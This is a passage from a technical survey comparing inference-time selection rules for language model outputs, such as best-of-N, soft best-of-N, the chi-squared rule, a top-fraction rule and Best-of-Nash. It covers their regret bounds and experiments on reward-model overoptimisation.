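Plots of accuracy against N support the theory more clearly. Where best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell, the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism with a tuned β was close to monotonic. Across a range of other β values, its accuracy still declined less than best-of-N's, but avoiding any decline usually required tuning. Larger β values also led to earlier acceptances, as expected from the formula for M.

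The researchers also ran a small test on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model judges open-ended answers. They used 128 questions, five subsets per question instead of 50, and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The results were too noisy to separate the methods on this task, the only one where answers were not simply right or wrong.

Huang and colleagues attribute the similar results to right-or-wrong grading, which suits a well-tuned best-of-N. They also note that pessimism can be too conservative when the reward model doesn't overrate bad answers. This happens in the running example if the third kind of response is in fact excellent, so that every score is correct. InferenceTimePessimism with β = 0.01 then earns 0.902 at any large N, while best-of-1,000 earns 0.963.

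The comparison also favours pessimism in one respect, because the researchers tuned β but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N. Sriraman and Block object that an optimally tuned best-of-N mostly outperformed the χ² rule in these experiments, either in accuracy or in the number of samples needed. The 2025 paper, which Block also co-wrote, describes the two methods as similar when N is well tuned. Its tables can't be used to settle the disagreement because they report best-of-N only at the fixed N. Sriraman and Block also prove that, for win rate, there is no limit to how many times larger the χ² rule's regret can be than that of a simpler rule, which picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of draws.

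InferenceTimePessimism is therefore useful in practice mainly when the user sets N too high. Best-of-N with 8,192 draws and a weak reward model can be worse than no selection, and the pessimistic rule limits this damage if β is reasonable. But the user still has to choose β, and the experiments report its best value for each combination of task, base model and reward model, which a user without true ratings could not identify. The models are also small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence about how often current reward models fail in the way OASST did.

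*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) compared χ²-regularised sampling with a different form of pessimism, a learned penalty that lowers the scores of unfamiliar responses. With up to 512 samples per prompt, the learned penalty was more robust to overoptimisation than the χ² rule, and combining the two was about as stable as using the learned penalty alone.

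## Do smoother or adaptive selection rules do better?

Best-of-N acts on every difference in score, however small. In the running example, one flawed response that scores 1 beats any number of good responses that score 0.9. Soft best-of-N makes the choice random instead. It draws N responses and returns y_i with probability

exp(r̂(x, y_i)/β) / Σ_j exp(r̂(x, y_j)/β).

A very small β gives best-of-N, and a very large β gives a single draw from the base model. For a fixed β, the output approaches the tilted distribution as N grows, so extra draws eventually stop changing it. With β = 0.1, the running example gives these expected true rewards:

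| N | Best-of-N | Soft best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.719 | 0.707 |
| 40 | 0.858 | 0.843 |
| 100 | 0.814 | 0.850 |
| 1,000 | 0.331 | 0.850 |

At small N, the soft rule does slightly worse because it sometimes returns a mediocre response when a good one is available. At large N, it does much better because it returns a flawed response only 2.5% of the time.

### What smoothing guarantees

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* bounds the distance to the tilted distribution π_β. If C(π_β) is the coverage of π_β, then

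KL(π_β ‖ soft best-of-N) ≤ log(1 + (C(π_β) − 1)/N).

The proof uses the fact that soft best-of-N divides a response's weight, exp(r̂/β), by the average weight of the N draws that include it, whereas π_β divides by the exact mean, Z. The average over draws is random, and the expected value of its reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of its expected value. Soft best-of-N's probability for a response y is therefore at least π_β's probability divided by 1 + (w(y) − 1)/N, where w(y) = exp(r̂/β)/Z. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over π_β gives the bound.

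In the running example with β = 0.1, C(π_β) is about 9.1, so the bound at N = 100 is 0.078 nats. A second version assumes only that scores lie between 0 and 1, but its bound is sinh²(1/(2β))/N, which is 55 nats in the same case.

The divergence can fall faster than 1/N, the rate the paper describes as the best possible. For two equally likely responses with scores of 0 and 1, and β = 1, the divergence is 0.111 at N = 1, 0.030 at N = 2 and 0.0066 at N = 4. The errors in the probabilities are of order 1/N, and KL divergence is roughly quadratic in small errors, so the divergence shrinks like 1/N².

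Aminian and colleagues bound the movement away from the base model. For scores between 0 and 1, soft best-of-N multiplies no response's probability by more than

N / (1 + (N − 1)·exp(−1/β)),

and the logarithm of this factor bounds the KL divergence. The factor is below both N and exp(1/β). With β = 0.1, exp(1/β) is about 22,000, so for ordinary values of N the bound is hardly better than the one for best-of-N.

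They also bound the regret against the best possible response. For this they replace r̂ and r* by percentile ranks under the base model, and measure the error by

τ_β = β · log(average of exp((r̂ − r*)²/β) over base-model responses).

This is close to the mean squared error when β is large and to the largest squared error on any response when β is small. Let C_r̂ be one divided by the base model's probability of the top-scoring responses, and C_r* the same for the truly best ones. Then

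regret ≤ √τ_β · (√C_r̂ + √C_r*) + √(2·log(1 + (C_r̂ − 1)/N)) + β·log C_r*.

For best-of-N, the last term disappears but τ_β becomes τ_0, the largest squared error. Smoothing thus replaces a worst-case error with something closer to an average one, but adds β·log C_r* to the bound. When N is large, the soft rule has the smaller bound if this added term is less than (√τ_0 − √τ_β) · (√C_r̂ + √C_r*). If the score is exactly right, smoothing only adds the term.

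But a smaller upper bound does not prove that the regret is smaller. In one of their numerical examples, the base model gives a best response 5% of the time and the reward model misjudges 5% of responses. At N = 256, the bound is about 9 for best-of-N and about 5 for the soft rule with the best β. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret can never exceed 1, and neither bound narrows its possible range.

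The experiments are more direct evidence. Aminian and colleagues generated answers to adversarial safety prompts with a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model, and GPT-4o judged how harmless the selected answers were. With a weak reward model, best-of-N got worse at large N, and smoothing reduced the decline. The effect was small, with plotted scores between about 0.48 and 0.52 on a normalised scale. With ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, harmlessness rose to about 0.85. The researchers also found that InferenceTimePessimism performed comparably to soft best-of-N. They chose β by grid search.

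### Reaching the same target with fewer draws

Another way to run soft best-of-N is to add independent random noise to each r̂/β and return the response with the highest total. The noise must follow a Gumbel distribution. *ExpBoN* (Liu, Wan and Gündüz, 2026) instead uses exponential noise with mean 1, which makes the output easier to analyse.

Let r_max be the highest possible score. A response's noisy total reaches r_max/β with probability exp((r̂ − r_max)/β), which is proportional to its weight in the tilted distribution. Exponential noise also has no memory: once a total has reached the threshold, the amount by which it exceeds it has the same distribution for every response. If at least one of the N totals reaches the threshold, the winner is therefore an exact sample from π_β. The chance that none does is ρ^N, where

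ρ = 1 − average of exp((r̂ − r_max)/β) over base-model responses.

In the running example with β = 0.1, each draw reaches the threshold with probability 0.04. With 100 draws, the output is an exact sample from π_β except in the 1.7% of cases where no total reaches the threshold. In an example with three possible outputs, Liu and colleagues found a KL divergence from π_β of 0.00036 at N = 10, compared with 0.0062 for soft best-of-N. They also proved that, for any set of draws, the exponential version has at least as high an expected score.

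Their regret bound has the same structure as that of Aminian and colleagues, but the part that depends on N shrinks geometrically, as (1 − 1/C_r̂)^N. The output distribution still converges to the distribution tilted by an imperfect score, and Liu and colleagues warn that converging faster may amplify overoptimisation.

The practical benefit so far is less computation. Any draw whose total reaches the threshold is a valid sample, so a program can check the draws in random order and stop at the first one that reaches it. Liu and colleagues used this in a system where a small model drafts reasoning steps and a large one helps judge them. At N = 16, stopping early cut estimated computation by 39% for one family of Qwen models and by 45% for another. Average accuracy stayed within 0.8 percentage points of the original system's.

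### Tuning the rule to the peak

A developer who has some true ratings can look for the selection strength at which true reward peaks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* does this with an algorithm called HedgeTune, which takes a set of responses with both reward-model scores and true rewards. It converts the scores to percentiles, estimates how expected true reward changes with the parameter that controls selection strength, and solves for the value at which the rate of change is zero. For best-of-N, the equation it solves is the integral condition given earlier.

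With many draws, the condition for the soft rule is simpler. As β falls, expected true reward rises if r* and r̂ are positively correlated among the responses that the rule returns, and falls if they are negatively correlated. It peaks where their covariance is zero. In the running example, the peak is at a β of about 0.077, the best value found earlier for a KL penalty, and the expected true reward there is barely higher than that of a well-tuned best-of-N.

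The paper also introduces Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number n from a Poisson distribution with mean μ and returns the best of n + 1 responses. The selected response's percentile u then has density

(μu + 1) · exp(μ(u − 1)).

If scores are uniformly distributed, best-of-Poisson's output distribution nearly matches the tilted distribution. At the same average score, its KL divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 nats higher than the tilted distribution's. Best-of-Poisson has a single continuous parameter, while soft best-of-N has both N and β.

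HedgeTune relies on a theorem that expected true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. The theorem holds if true reward rises with the score up to some percentile and falls after it, but it is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. For a counterexample, suppose a response at percentile u of the score has true reward 1 + u − 2u^10 + 2.9u^100, so that quality dips among high scorers and recovers at the very top. Best-of-N then has an expected true reward of 1.35 at N = 1, 1.39 at N = 2, 1.10 at N = 20 and 1.62 at N = 100. A solver could stop at the first peak, or even at the trough.

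The ratings must also include the flawed responses that cause the trouble. In the running example, a set of 500 rated responses has a 61% chance of containing no flawed ones. True reward would then appear to keep rising with the score, and the algorithm would recommend selecting as hard as possible. The paper suggests getting the ratings once, from a language model acting as judge or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use, but the quality of the tuned rule is then limited by how well that substitute measures true reward.

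In one test, the researchers generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the true reward fall as the score rose among the top 5%. From about N = 50 onwards, the tuned soft rule achieved about 10% higher expected true reward than best-of-N. In another test, they trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Tuning any of the three rules avoided the decline in cases where true reward rose and then fell, but the best setting was not to select when a reward model was always at odds with the true reward.

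### Adapting to the shape of the scores

*Best-of-Tails* sets the strength of selection separately for each prompt, without true ratings, based on how the scores spread out below their maximum. It rescales the maximum to 1 and models the fraction of responses that score within u of it as u^(1/κ). Under this model, 79% of responses score within 0.1 of the maximum when κ = 10, which the paper calls a heavy tail, but only 1% do when κ = 0.5, a light tail.

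The average score under this model is κ/(1 + κ). With κ = 10 the average is 0.91, so harder selection can add at most 0.09, which may not justify the extra exposure to errors in the score. With κ = 0.5 the average is 0.33, so there is much more to gain, but high scorers are rare and a gentle rule barely raises their chance of being selected. The paper therefore recommends caution for heavy tails and aggressive selection for light ones.

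To apply this, the method sorts the N scores, takes the top K (about √N) and estimates κ with the Hill estimator, a standard tool for measuring tails:

κ̂ = average over the top K of log((1 − r_(K+1)) / (1 − r_(i))),

where r_(i) is the i-th highest score. It then sets α = 1 + κ̂/(κ̂ + κ_0), where κ_0 is a chosen constant, and picks a response with probability proportional to

(1 + (α − 1)·r̂/β)^(1/(α−1)).

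As α approaches 1, this becomes the exponential weight of soft best-of-N. At α = 2, it is the linear weight 1 + r̂/β.

The linear weight is meant to reproduce the χ² rule but leaves out its cut-off, the score below which a response gets no probability. This omission matters a great deal because subtracting a constant from every score changes linear weights after normalisation, though it doesn't change exponential ones. In the running example, the expected true reward reaches up to 0.889 under the χ² rule with its cut-off. Without the cut-off, mediocre responses keep most of the probability and the expected true reward stays below 0.50 for every β.

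The argument about tails also compares approximate upper bounds on regret rather than regret itself. And κ̂ depends only on the scores, so the shape of the tail can show how much the score could increase, but not whether the higher-scoring responses are actually better.

*Best-of-Tails* reports experiments on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH with three base models, four reward models and N up to 1,024. The adaptive rule reached higher peak accuracy than the paper's pessimistic rule, and it did not decline at large N as best-of-N and soft best-of-N did. The pessimistic rule stopped improving early, perhaps partly because of the missing cut-off. According to the paper, κ̂ is noisy below about 50 samples and can be wrong when the scores form several clusters, and the formula for α is a heuristic.

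### Penalising unfamiliar responses

The learned penalty in *From Curiosity to Caution* changes the scores instead of the way the rule picks among them. The method, called caution, takes an internal layer of the reward model and trains a small second network to predict that layer's output on ordinary base-model responses. Training needs prompts but no ratings. The second network should predict well on familiar kinds of response and badly on unfamiliar ones, so its squared error serves as the penalty. The method returns the draw with the highest value of

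r̂(x, y) − a · (squared prediction error on x and y),

where a sets the strength of the penalty.

In the running example, this would work very well if the flawed responses looked unfamiliar. A penalty slightly above 0.1 would rank them below the good ones, and expected true reward would approach 0.9 as N grew. If the third kind of response were excellent but equally unfamiliar, the same penalty would lower expected true reward by 0.1. The penalty would also miss flawed responses written in a familiar style.

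The paper proves a guarantee for a simplified model in which responses are vectors and true reward is a linear function of them. Under further conditions on the score and both networks, caution beats best-of-N by an amount that grows at least as fast as √(log N). As N grows, the gap in reward between caution's choice and the truly best of the N draws also becomes negligible relative to the best draw's reward. The theorem does not show that prediction error in a real reward model identifies overrated text.

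The evidence for that is experimental. The researchers sampled from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, scored the outputs with OASST, and trained the predictor only on GSM8K. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Task | Score alone | Score with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
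| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, combining the penalty with the reward model nearly eliminated the decline. On the other two tasks, the penalty did better without the reward model, so OASST's scores made selection worse there. Almost any selection rule would improve by ignoring such scores.

Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one reported example, the penalty moved a wrong answer from first place among 1,000 to 996th, but the answer had also ignored the required format. Familiarity alone doesn't explain the results. When the second network learned to predict a random network instead of the reward model's own layer, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution at its best weight. Predictors that fitted the layer more closely also tended to do worse, apparently because they predicted unfamiliar responses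 too well.

### A guarantee, or another parameter to tune?

Soft best-of-N and its exponential variant have proven bounds on true regret that apply to language models in general. These bounds are informative only when β is fairly large or the reward model's error is small even on the responses it rates least accurately. As the comparison of KL and χ² penalties showed, no choice of β gives the tilted distribution the best possible worst-case rate, and drawing more responses only brings these rules closer to that distribution. *Best-of-Tails* also proves a regret bound for any rule that reweights the base model's responses, including its own rule. That bound is loose, and in the running example it exceeds 0.9, the largest possible regret, at every setting. HedgeTune can find the best setting, but it needs true ratings to do so. *Best-of-Tails* and caution run without true ratings, but the user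 must still choose β, κ_0 or a.

Replacing N with another parameter is useful if the new one is easier to set. In the running example, these are the settings that give an expected true reward of at least 0.80:

| Rule | Parameter | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N | 17 to 117 |
| Soft best-of-N, many draws | β | 0.04 to 0.13 |
| χ² rule, many draws | β | 0.001 to 0.063 |

The range for N spans a factor of seven, the range for the soft rule's β only a factor of three, and the range for the χ² rule a factor of more than sixty. The exact ranges depend on the example, but the soft rule is sensitive to β in general because β sits inside an exponential, where a modest change can multiply the weight of a top-scoring response many times over. Keeping N moderate protects against a β that is too small. With 40 draws, even β = 0 only turns the soft rule into best-of-40, which earns 0.858.

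## Do the answers change when quality is judged by comparisons?

The guarantees so far measure regret in expected true reward, which treats r* as a number worth averaging. Sriraman and Block, whose paper appeared at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, doubt that it usually is one. Developers train most reward models on comparisons, and they often evaluate chat models by how often a judge prefers their answers to another model's. Nobody observes r* itself, so it may mean little beyond the order in which it puts responses. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores too. They therefore measure a response distribution π by its win rate against the base model,

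R(π) = P(r*(y) > r*(y′)) + ½ · P(r*(y) = r*(y′)),

where y comes from π and y′ from π_ref. Regret becomes R(π*) − R(π̂).

The comparisons here use the true reward. Best-of-N's win rate of N/(N+1) uses the score r̂ instead, and *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that a method can have a high win rate by the score and still have high regret. In the running example, best-of-1,000 wins 98% of comparisons by the score but only 35% by the true reward.

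In that example, a good response wins against the base model 95% of the time, a mediocre one 45% of the time, and a flawed one almost never. The comparator gives only good responses, so its win rate is 95%.

### Tuned best-of-N is optimal for win rate

Sriraman and Block prove that, up to a constant factor,

regret of best-of-N ≤ N · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + E_M, with M = N / log(1/ε_pw).

Here ε_pw is the pairwise error and E_M is the part of the comparator's probability above M times the base model's.

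The first of the proof's three parts replaces the comparator with π*_M, the closest distribution that gives no response more than M times its base-model probability. This lowers the win rate by at most E_M. The second part judges π*_M by r̂ instead of r*. On pairs from the base model, r̂ and r* disagree at an average rate of ε_pw. Because of the limit of M on π*_M, the switch lowers the win rate by at most M · ε_pw.

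The second part compares π*_M with best-of-N under r̂. As in the proof for expected reward, best-of-N scores at least as well as an imaginary selector that uses the same draws to imitate π*_M, and that selector scores at most ½ · exp(−N/M) below π*_M.

The third part switches from r̂ back to r* for best-of-N's own output. Best-of-N multiplies no response's probability by more than N, so this costs at most N · ε_pw. Altogether,

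regret ≤ E_M + (M + N) · ε_pw + ½ · exp(−N/M).

The theorem follows from the stated choice of M. The sum gives a slightly tighter bound than the theorem, because the theorem's first term doesn't need its logarithm. In the running example, M = 10 and N = 40 give a bound of 0.11, while the actual regret is 0.044. The bound on lost reward was much looser.

Win rate and expected reward behave differently in the last part of the proof. In the worst-case problems for expected reward, best-of-N can often return badly overrated responses even when the squared error is small. For win rate, a small pairwise error limits how often r̂ gets the order wrong at all, and selecting from N draws multiplies that frequency by at most N. Since E_M is at most C/M, setting N to about √(C/ε_pw) gives a regret of about √(C · ε_pw), ignoring logarithms.

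No method can improve on this bound in general, apart from the logarithm. For any method and any ε below ½, Sriraman and Block construct a problem with pairwise error of at most ε on which

regret ≥ (1/6) · (the smallest value of M · ε + E_M over all M ≥ 1).

The proof gives every response the same score, which fixes the method's output distribution. At least half of the base model's probability must then lie on responses whose probability the method at most doubles. From those responses, the proof chooses a set A with probability ε under the base model and sets the true reward to 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. If ε = 0.001 and the comparator produces responses in A 100 times as often as the base model, it does so 10% of the time. The method does so at most 0.2% of the time, and its regret is half the difference, or at least 0.049. The theorem assumes that no single response has positive probability,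 which is nearly true of long answers but not of short factual ones.

A second lower bound limits how few draws a method can use, even with a perfect score. Suppose only a fraction 1/M of the base model's responses are good. All N draws miss that fraction with probability (1 − 1/M)^N, and the regret is then ½. Any method therefore needs at least about M · log(1/(2δ)) draws to reach a regret of δ, and best-of-N needs about that many.

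Under these results, best-of-N is optimal only when N is chosen well, and the right N depends on ε_pw and on how far the comparator is from the base model. If N is too large, best-of-N still overoptimises.

### Choosing at random from the top fraction

To prevent that decline, Sriraman and Block look for the distribution that maximises the average score minus R_max · E_M, where E_M now measures how much of the output distribution's own probability exceeds a cap of M times the base model's probability. Moving a unit of probability onto a response raises the average score by at most R_max, so exceeding the cap never increases the objective. The best distribution under the cap multiplies the probability of the top-scoring 1/M of base-model responses by M and gives the rest zero probability.

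In practice, the rule draws N responses, keeps the top N/M of them (rounded up) and returns one of these at random. Up to N = M, it is the same as best-of-N. Beyond that, the number of responses it keeps grows with N, so it never multiplies any response's probability by more than M. The third part of the proof then costs M · ε_pw instead of N · ε_pw, and up to a constant factor,

regret ≤ E_M + M · ε_pw + 1/N.

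With M = 10 in the running example, the rule approaches a 1% chance of a flawed response and a 99% chance of a good one.

| N | Win rate, best-of-N | Win rate, top tenth | True reward, top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.719 |
| 40 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.801 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.834 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.874 |
| No limit | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.891 |

At N = 40, the rule does worse than best-of-N. Good and flawed responses together make up 10.1% of the base model's output, so the top four of 40 draws often include a mediocre one. With the stricter setting M = 20, the win rate is 0.91 at N = 40 and 0.93 with unlimited draws.

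The 1/N term in the bound is correct only when scores never tie. The proof breaks ties with random numbers, then wrongly assumes that the rule's selection is independent of them. In the example, where ties are common, the shortfall from the limit shrinks more like 1/√N. Sriraman and Block's analysis of other opponents allows for ties and gives a term that shrinks more slowly than 1/N, √(M/N).

They describe the rule as monotone in N, but this applies to the guarantee rather than to performance. Without ties, a rule that keeps k of N draws has a win rate by the score of exactly

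1 − (k + 1) / (2(N + 1)).

For M = 10, this falls from 0.909 at N = 10 to 0.875 at N = 11, because the rule then keeps two responses instead of one. Choosing N as a multiple of M avoids these drops.

As N grows, the formula approaches 1 − 1/(2M), the win rate of the threshold rule that Beirami and colleagues compared with best-of-N. The two rules have the same target distribution, but the threshold rule needs the cut-off in advance, while the top-fraction rule estimates it from the draws.

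M is also fairly easy to set. With many draws in the running example, any M from about 8 to 111 gives an expected true reward of at least 0.80. In relative terms, that range is wider than the range for N in best-of-N and narrower than the range for β in the χ² rule. Unlike β, M doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

### Why the χ² rule can do much worse

InferenceTimePessimism weights responses by how far they score above a cut-off. Weighting by the size of the score can be harmful if the goal is win rate. Sriraman and Block give a counterexample with three responses, and the numbers here are one instance of it.

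| Response | Probability under π_ref | True reward r* | Score r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Best | 0.0999 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Overrated | 0.0001 | 0 | 1 |

The comparator always gives the best response. The top-tenth rule returns the overrated response 0.1% of the time, and its regret is about 0.001. The χ² rule does best when its cut-off is zero, but it then gives the overrated response 20 times the weight of the best one, returns it 2% of the time, and has a regret of 0.019. If the best response scored 0.0001 instead of 0.05, no β would achieve a regret below 0.45, the regret of a single draw from the base model. The top-tenth rule would be unaffected, because the order of the scores would be the same.

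The problem comes more from the scale of the scores than from the χ² penalty itself. If the χ² rule used percentile ranks under the base model instead of raw scores, its regret in this example would be within about 10% of the top-tenth rule's.

Under expected reward, the top-fraction rule has a weaker guarantee than the χ² rule. It fails on the same problems as best-of-N, with M in place of N. If M is chosen from C and ε_RM alone, the worst-case regret is therefore of order ε_RM^(2/3), while the χ² rule achieves order ε_RM.

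### Win rate against another model

Public leaderboards usually compare a model with a fixed strong opponent rather than with its own base model. Let q be the opponent's response distribution, and let L be the largest ratio of q's probability to the base model's. Sriraman and Block show that the cost of ranking errors grows by a factor of L, because the opponent may write the responses that r̂ misranks up to L times as often as the base model does. For best-of-N,

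regret ≤ L · N · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + E_M,

again up to a constant factor and with M = N / log(1/ε_pw).

L is the worst-case coverage of the opponent, and it can be extremely large for long answers. In a footnote, Sriraman and Block reject the same kind of assumption about comparators as unrealistic for long generations. They adopt it for opponents to keep the proof simple, and they leave open whether the factor of L is necessary. Until someone removes that factor, the theorem guarantees little for a small model competing with a much stronger one.

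Which of two models wins more often can also depend on the opponent. In the running example, one model gives good responses 45% of the time and flawed ones 55% of the time, while another always gives mediocre ones. The first model has a lower win rate than the second against the base model (0.43 versus 0.45), but a higher one against an opponent that always gives good responses (0.225 versus 0).

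### When to use expected reward and when to use win rate

When rewards are right-or-wrong, expected reward and win rate agree. If the base model is correct with probability p and a method is correct with probability a, the method's win rate against the base model is ½(1 − p) + ½a. Regret in win rate is therefore half of regret in expected reward, and a well-tuned best-of-N is optimal up to logarithmic factors under both analyses.

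For graded rewards, Huang and colleagues bound the lost reward, while Sriraman and Block bound the lost comparisons. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that the two results do not formally contradict each other. Their view that best-of-N's suboptimality is an artefact is therefore too dismissive, because the loss is real when the size of the reward matters.

A small pairwise error can allow a large loss of reward even when rewards lie between 0 and 1, not only in the unbounded case from their appendix. Suppose that 99% of a base model's attempts at a hard problem are worthless, 0.5% are partial solutions with a true reward of 0.1, and 0.5% are complete solutions with a true reward of 1. The score ranks partial solutions above complete ones and gets everything else in the right order. Its pairwise error is only 0.00005, since a random pair rarely contains both a partial and a complete solution.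 Best-of-1,000 returns a partial solution 99% of the time. Its regret against a comparator that always gives complete solutions is 0.005 in win rate and 0.89 in expected reward. The win-rate regret is small because partial and complete solutions both beat nearly all of the base model's attempts.

Win rate also doesn't measure how bad a failure is. If a flawed response in the running example deleted a user's files, its true reward might be −50 instead of 0. It would still lose almost every comparison, so no win rate would change, and best-of-40 would still beat the base model 91% of the time. But expected true reward would be 0.40 for a single draw and −1.10 for best-of-40. For rare, severe failures such as dangerous medical advice or destructive commands, expected reward is the better measure, provided that someone can quantify how bad the failure is.

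Win rate is a better measure than average reward when the reward model's scale is arbitrary, because a rise of 0.1 in average reward then has no clear interpretation. For example, people can say which of two polite emails they prefer, but not how many units of quality separate them.

When many people make comparisons, the results carry some information about how much better one response is than another. The Bradley–Terry model, the standard way to fit scores to comparisons, turns a 90% preference into a score difference of 2.2 and a 60% preference into one of 0.4. However, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* why this doesn't recover average benefit when people differ. If each person makes one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two responses produces the same data as one that splits evenly between strong opposing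 preferences. Estimating expected reward then requires additional information, such as several judgements per person or a direct measure of harm.

### Preferences that no score can represent

When we use a win rate based on r*, we still assume that a single score ranks every response. A group's preferences may not fit such a ranking, even if each person's do. Suppose a third of users rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. The majority preferences then form a Condorcet cycle, in which two thirds of users prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

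A reward model fitted to such preferences still produces a ranking. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and no restriction on its form, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability that a random person prefers the response to a random candidate. If the candidates come from the base model, this score is the win rate against the base model, so the ranking depends on what that model tends to write. If it writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, their Borda scores are 0.57, 0.50 and 0.43. A ranks first because most users prefer it to B, the most common response. Best-of-N then returns A whenever A is among the samples, even though two thirds of users prefer C, the lowest-ranked response, to A.

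An alternative is to treat the choice as a game between two players. Each player picks a probability distribution over responses and draws a response from it, and the player whose response people prefer wins. P*(π ≻ π′) is the probability that distribution π wins against π′. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing distribution. Because the game is symmetric, an equilibrium distribution wins at least half the time against any other distribution. In the example, it gives each of the three answers with probability ⅓. If one response beats every other, the equilibrium always returns it. In social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, this solution is called a maximal lottery.

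The duality gap measures how far a distribution is from equilibrium:

DualGap(π) = max over π₁ of P*(π₁ ≻ π) − min over π₂ of P*(π ≻ π₂) = 2 · (max over y of P*(y ≻ π)) − 1.

The gap is zero at equilibrium. Always returning A has a gap of 2 · ⅔ − 1 = ⅓, because C beats A two thirds of the time.

Halpern and colleagues also bound how far the equilibrium's average utility can fall below the best achievable. Suppose each person assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and makes one comparison by the Bradley–Terry rule, with a sharpness η that sets how reliably they choose the response they value more. For large η, the best achievable average utility is at most about η/2 times the equilibrium's, and no rule based on such comparisons has a better worst-case factor. For the response with the highest Borda score, the worst-case factor is at least about η and may be as large as order η².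 These results assume exact knowledge of the population's preferences.

### Best-of-Nash and Nash Mirror Descent

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, compute the equilibrium among samples from a fixed base model, whereas earlier work trained language models towards it. They replace the reward model with a preference model, P̂, which estimates the probability that people prefer one response to another.

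Their method, Best-of-Nash, draws N responses and queries P̂ on every pair. It then finds the equilibrium among the N responses by linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under linear constraints. This equilibrium is a distribution over the N responses, and the user receives one response drawn at random from it.

Nash Mirror Descent approximates the same equilibrium by repeated play. It starts with equal weights on the N responses. In each round, it computes the probability that each response beats the current mixture, and multiplies the response's weight by the exponential of that probability divided by β. It then takes a second step, using the same win probabilities as a forecast of the next round. The final output averages the mixtures from all the rounds, because when preferences form a cycle, the weights can keep shifting among the responses while their average settles.

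The time to solve the linear program grows as N^3.5, while each round of Nash Mirror Descent takes time of order N². Both methods need N(N − 1)/2 comparisons. At N = 64, that is 2,016 comparisons, while best-of-N needs 64 scores.

The guarantees depend on the preference model's error, ε, defined by

ε² = average of (P̂(y ≻ y′) − P*(y ≻ y′))² over pairs from the base model,

and on C_uni, the largest coverage of any response distribution. If N is at least 4 · log(2/ε) · C_uni, the duality gap is at most 3 · ε · C_uni for Best-of-Nash and 5 · ε · C_uni for Nash Mirror Descent.

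To prove this, Hosseini and colleagues consider the response that would most often beat the method's output. With enough draws, the sample almost certainly includes that response, and under P̂ no sampled response beats the output more than half the time. The last step replaces P̂ with P*, which introduces an error. Both players' distributions may differ from the base model, and each multiplies the error by at most √C_uni, which gives a bound of ε · C_uni.

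The matching lower bound uses K equally likely responses, so C_uni = K. Under P̂, response 1 narrowly beats every other response, and all the others tie. Response 1 is the best in one possible world, while in the other, response 2 beats it and ties with the rest. P̂ is wrong about only one pair, and that pair is so rare that an average error of ε allows an error of order ε · K on it. The method cannot distinguish these worlds, and in one of them its gap is at least ε · C_uni / (2√2).

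With a reward model, by comparison, the best possible regret is of order ε_RM · √C. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that poor coverage hurts more under general preferences. An error in a response's score affects its comparisons with many other responses, while a preference model's error can be large but confined to a single pair. The benchmark is also harder to meet, because the output has to compare well with every possible response instead of one chosen comparator.

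C_uni is one divided by the probability of the base model's rarest response, because the distribution with the largest coverage always returns that response. For the 100-token responses counted earlier, C_uni is at least 10^470, so the theorem requires more draws than anyone could make, and its bound is informative only if ε is below about 10^−470. In the running example, with each kind treated as a single response, C_uni is 1,000 and ε is about 0.045. The bound for Best-of-Nash is then 134, which is uninformative because the gap can never exceed 1. A useful guarantee would have to restrict the opponents to distributions near the base model. Halpern and colleagues describe a training version of the game that penalises both players' KL divergence from the base model. This version keeps its guarantee on average utility when the rival policies can move no further from the base model than the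 equilibrium does.

Replacing the score with a preference model doesn't prevent overoptimisation either. If P̂ follows a single ranking, the top-ranked draw beats all the others and Best-of-Nash reduces to best-of-N.

### Tests on three datasets

Hosseini and colleagues tested both methods on 100 prompts from each of three datasets: TL;DR (summaries), HelpSteer2 (general helpfulness) and UltraFeedback (following instructions). The base model and the preference model were both Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters, and N was 64. DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared each output with a reference answer from the dataset, once in each order, and the researchers counted differing verdicts as a tie. They also tested a simpler rule, Borda best-of-N, which uses the same preference model but returns the sampled output with the highest average win probability against the others.

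| Dataset | Base model | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent | Borda best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% | 72.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% | 45.7% |

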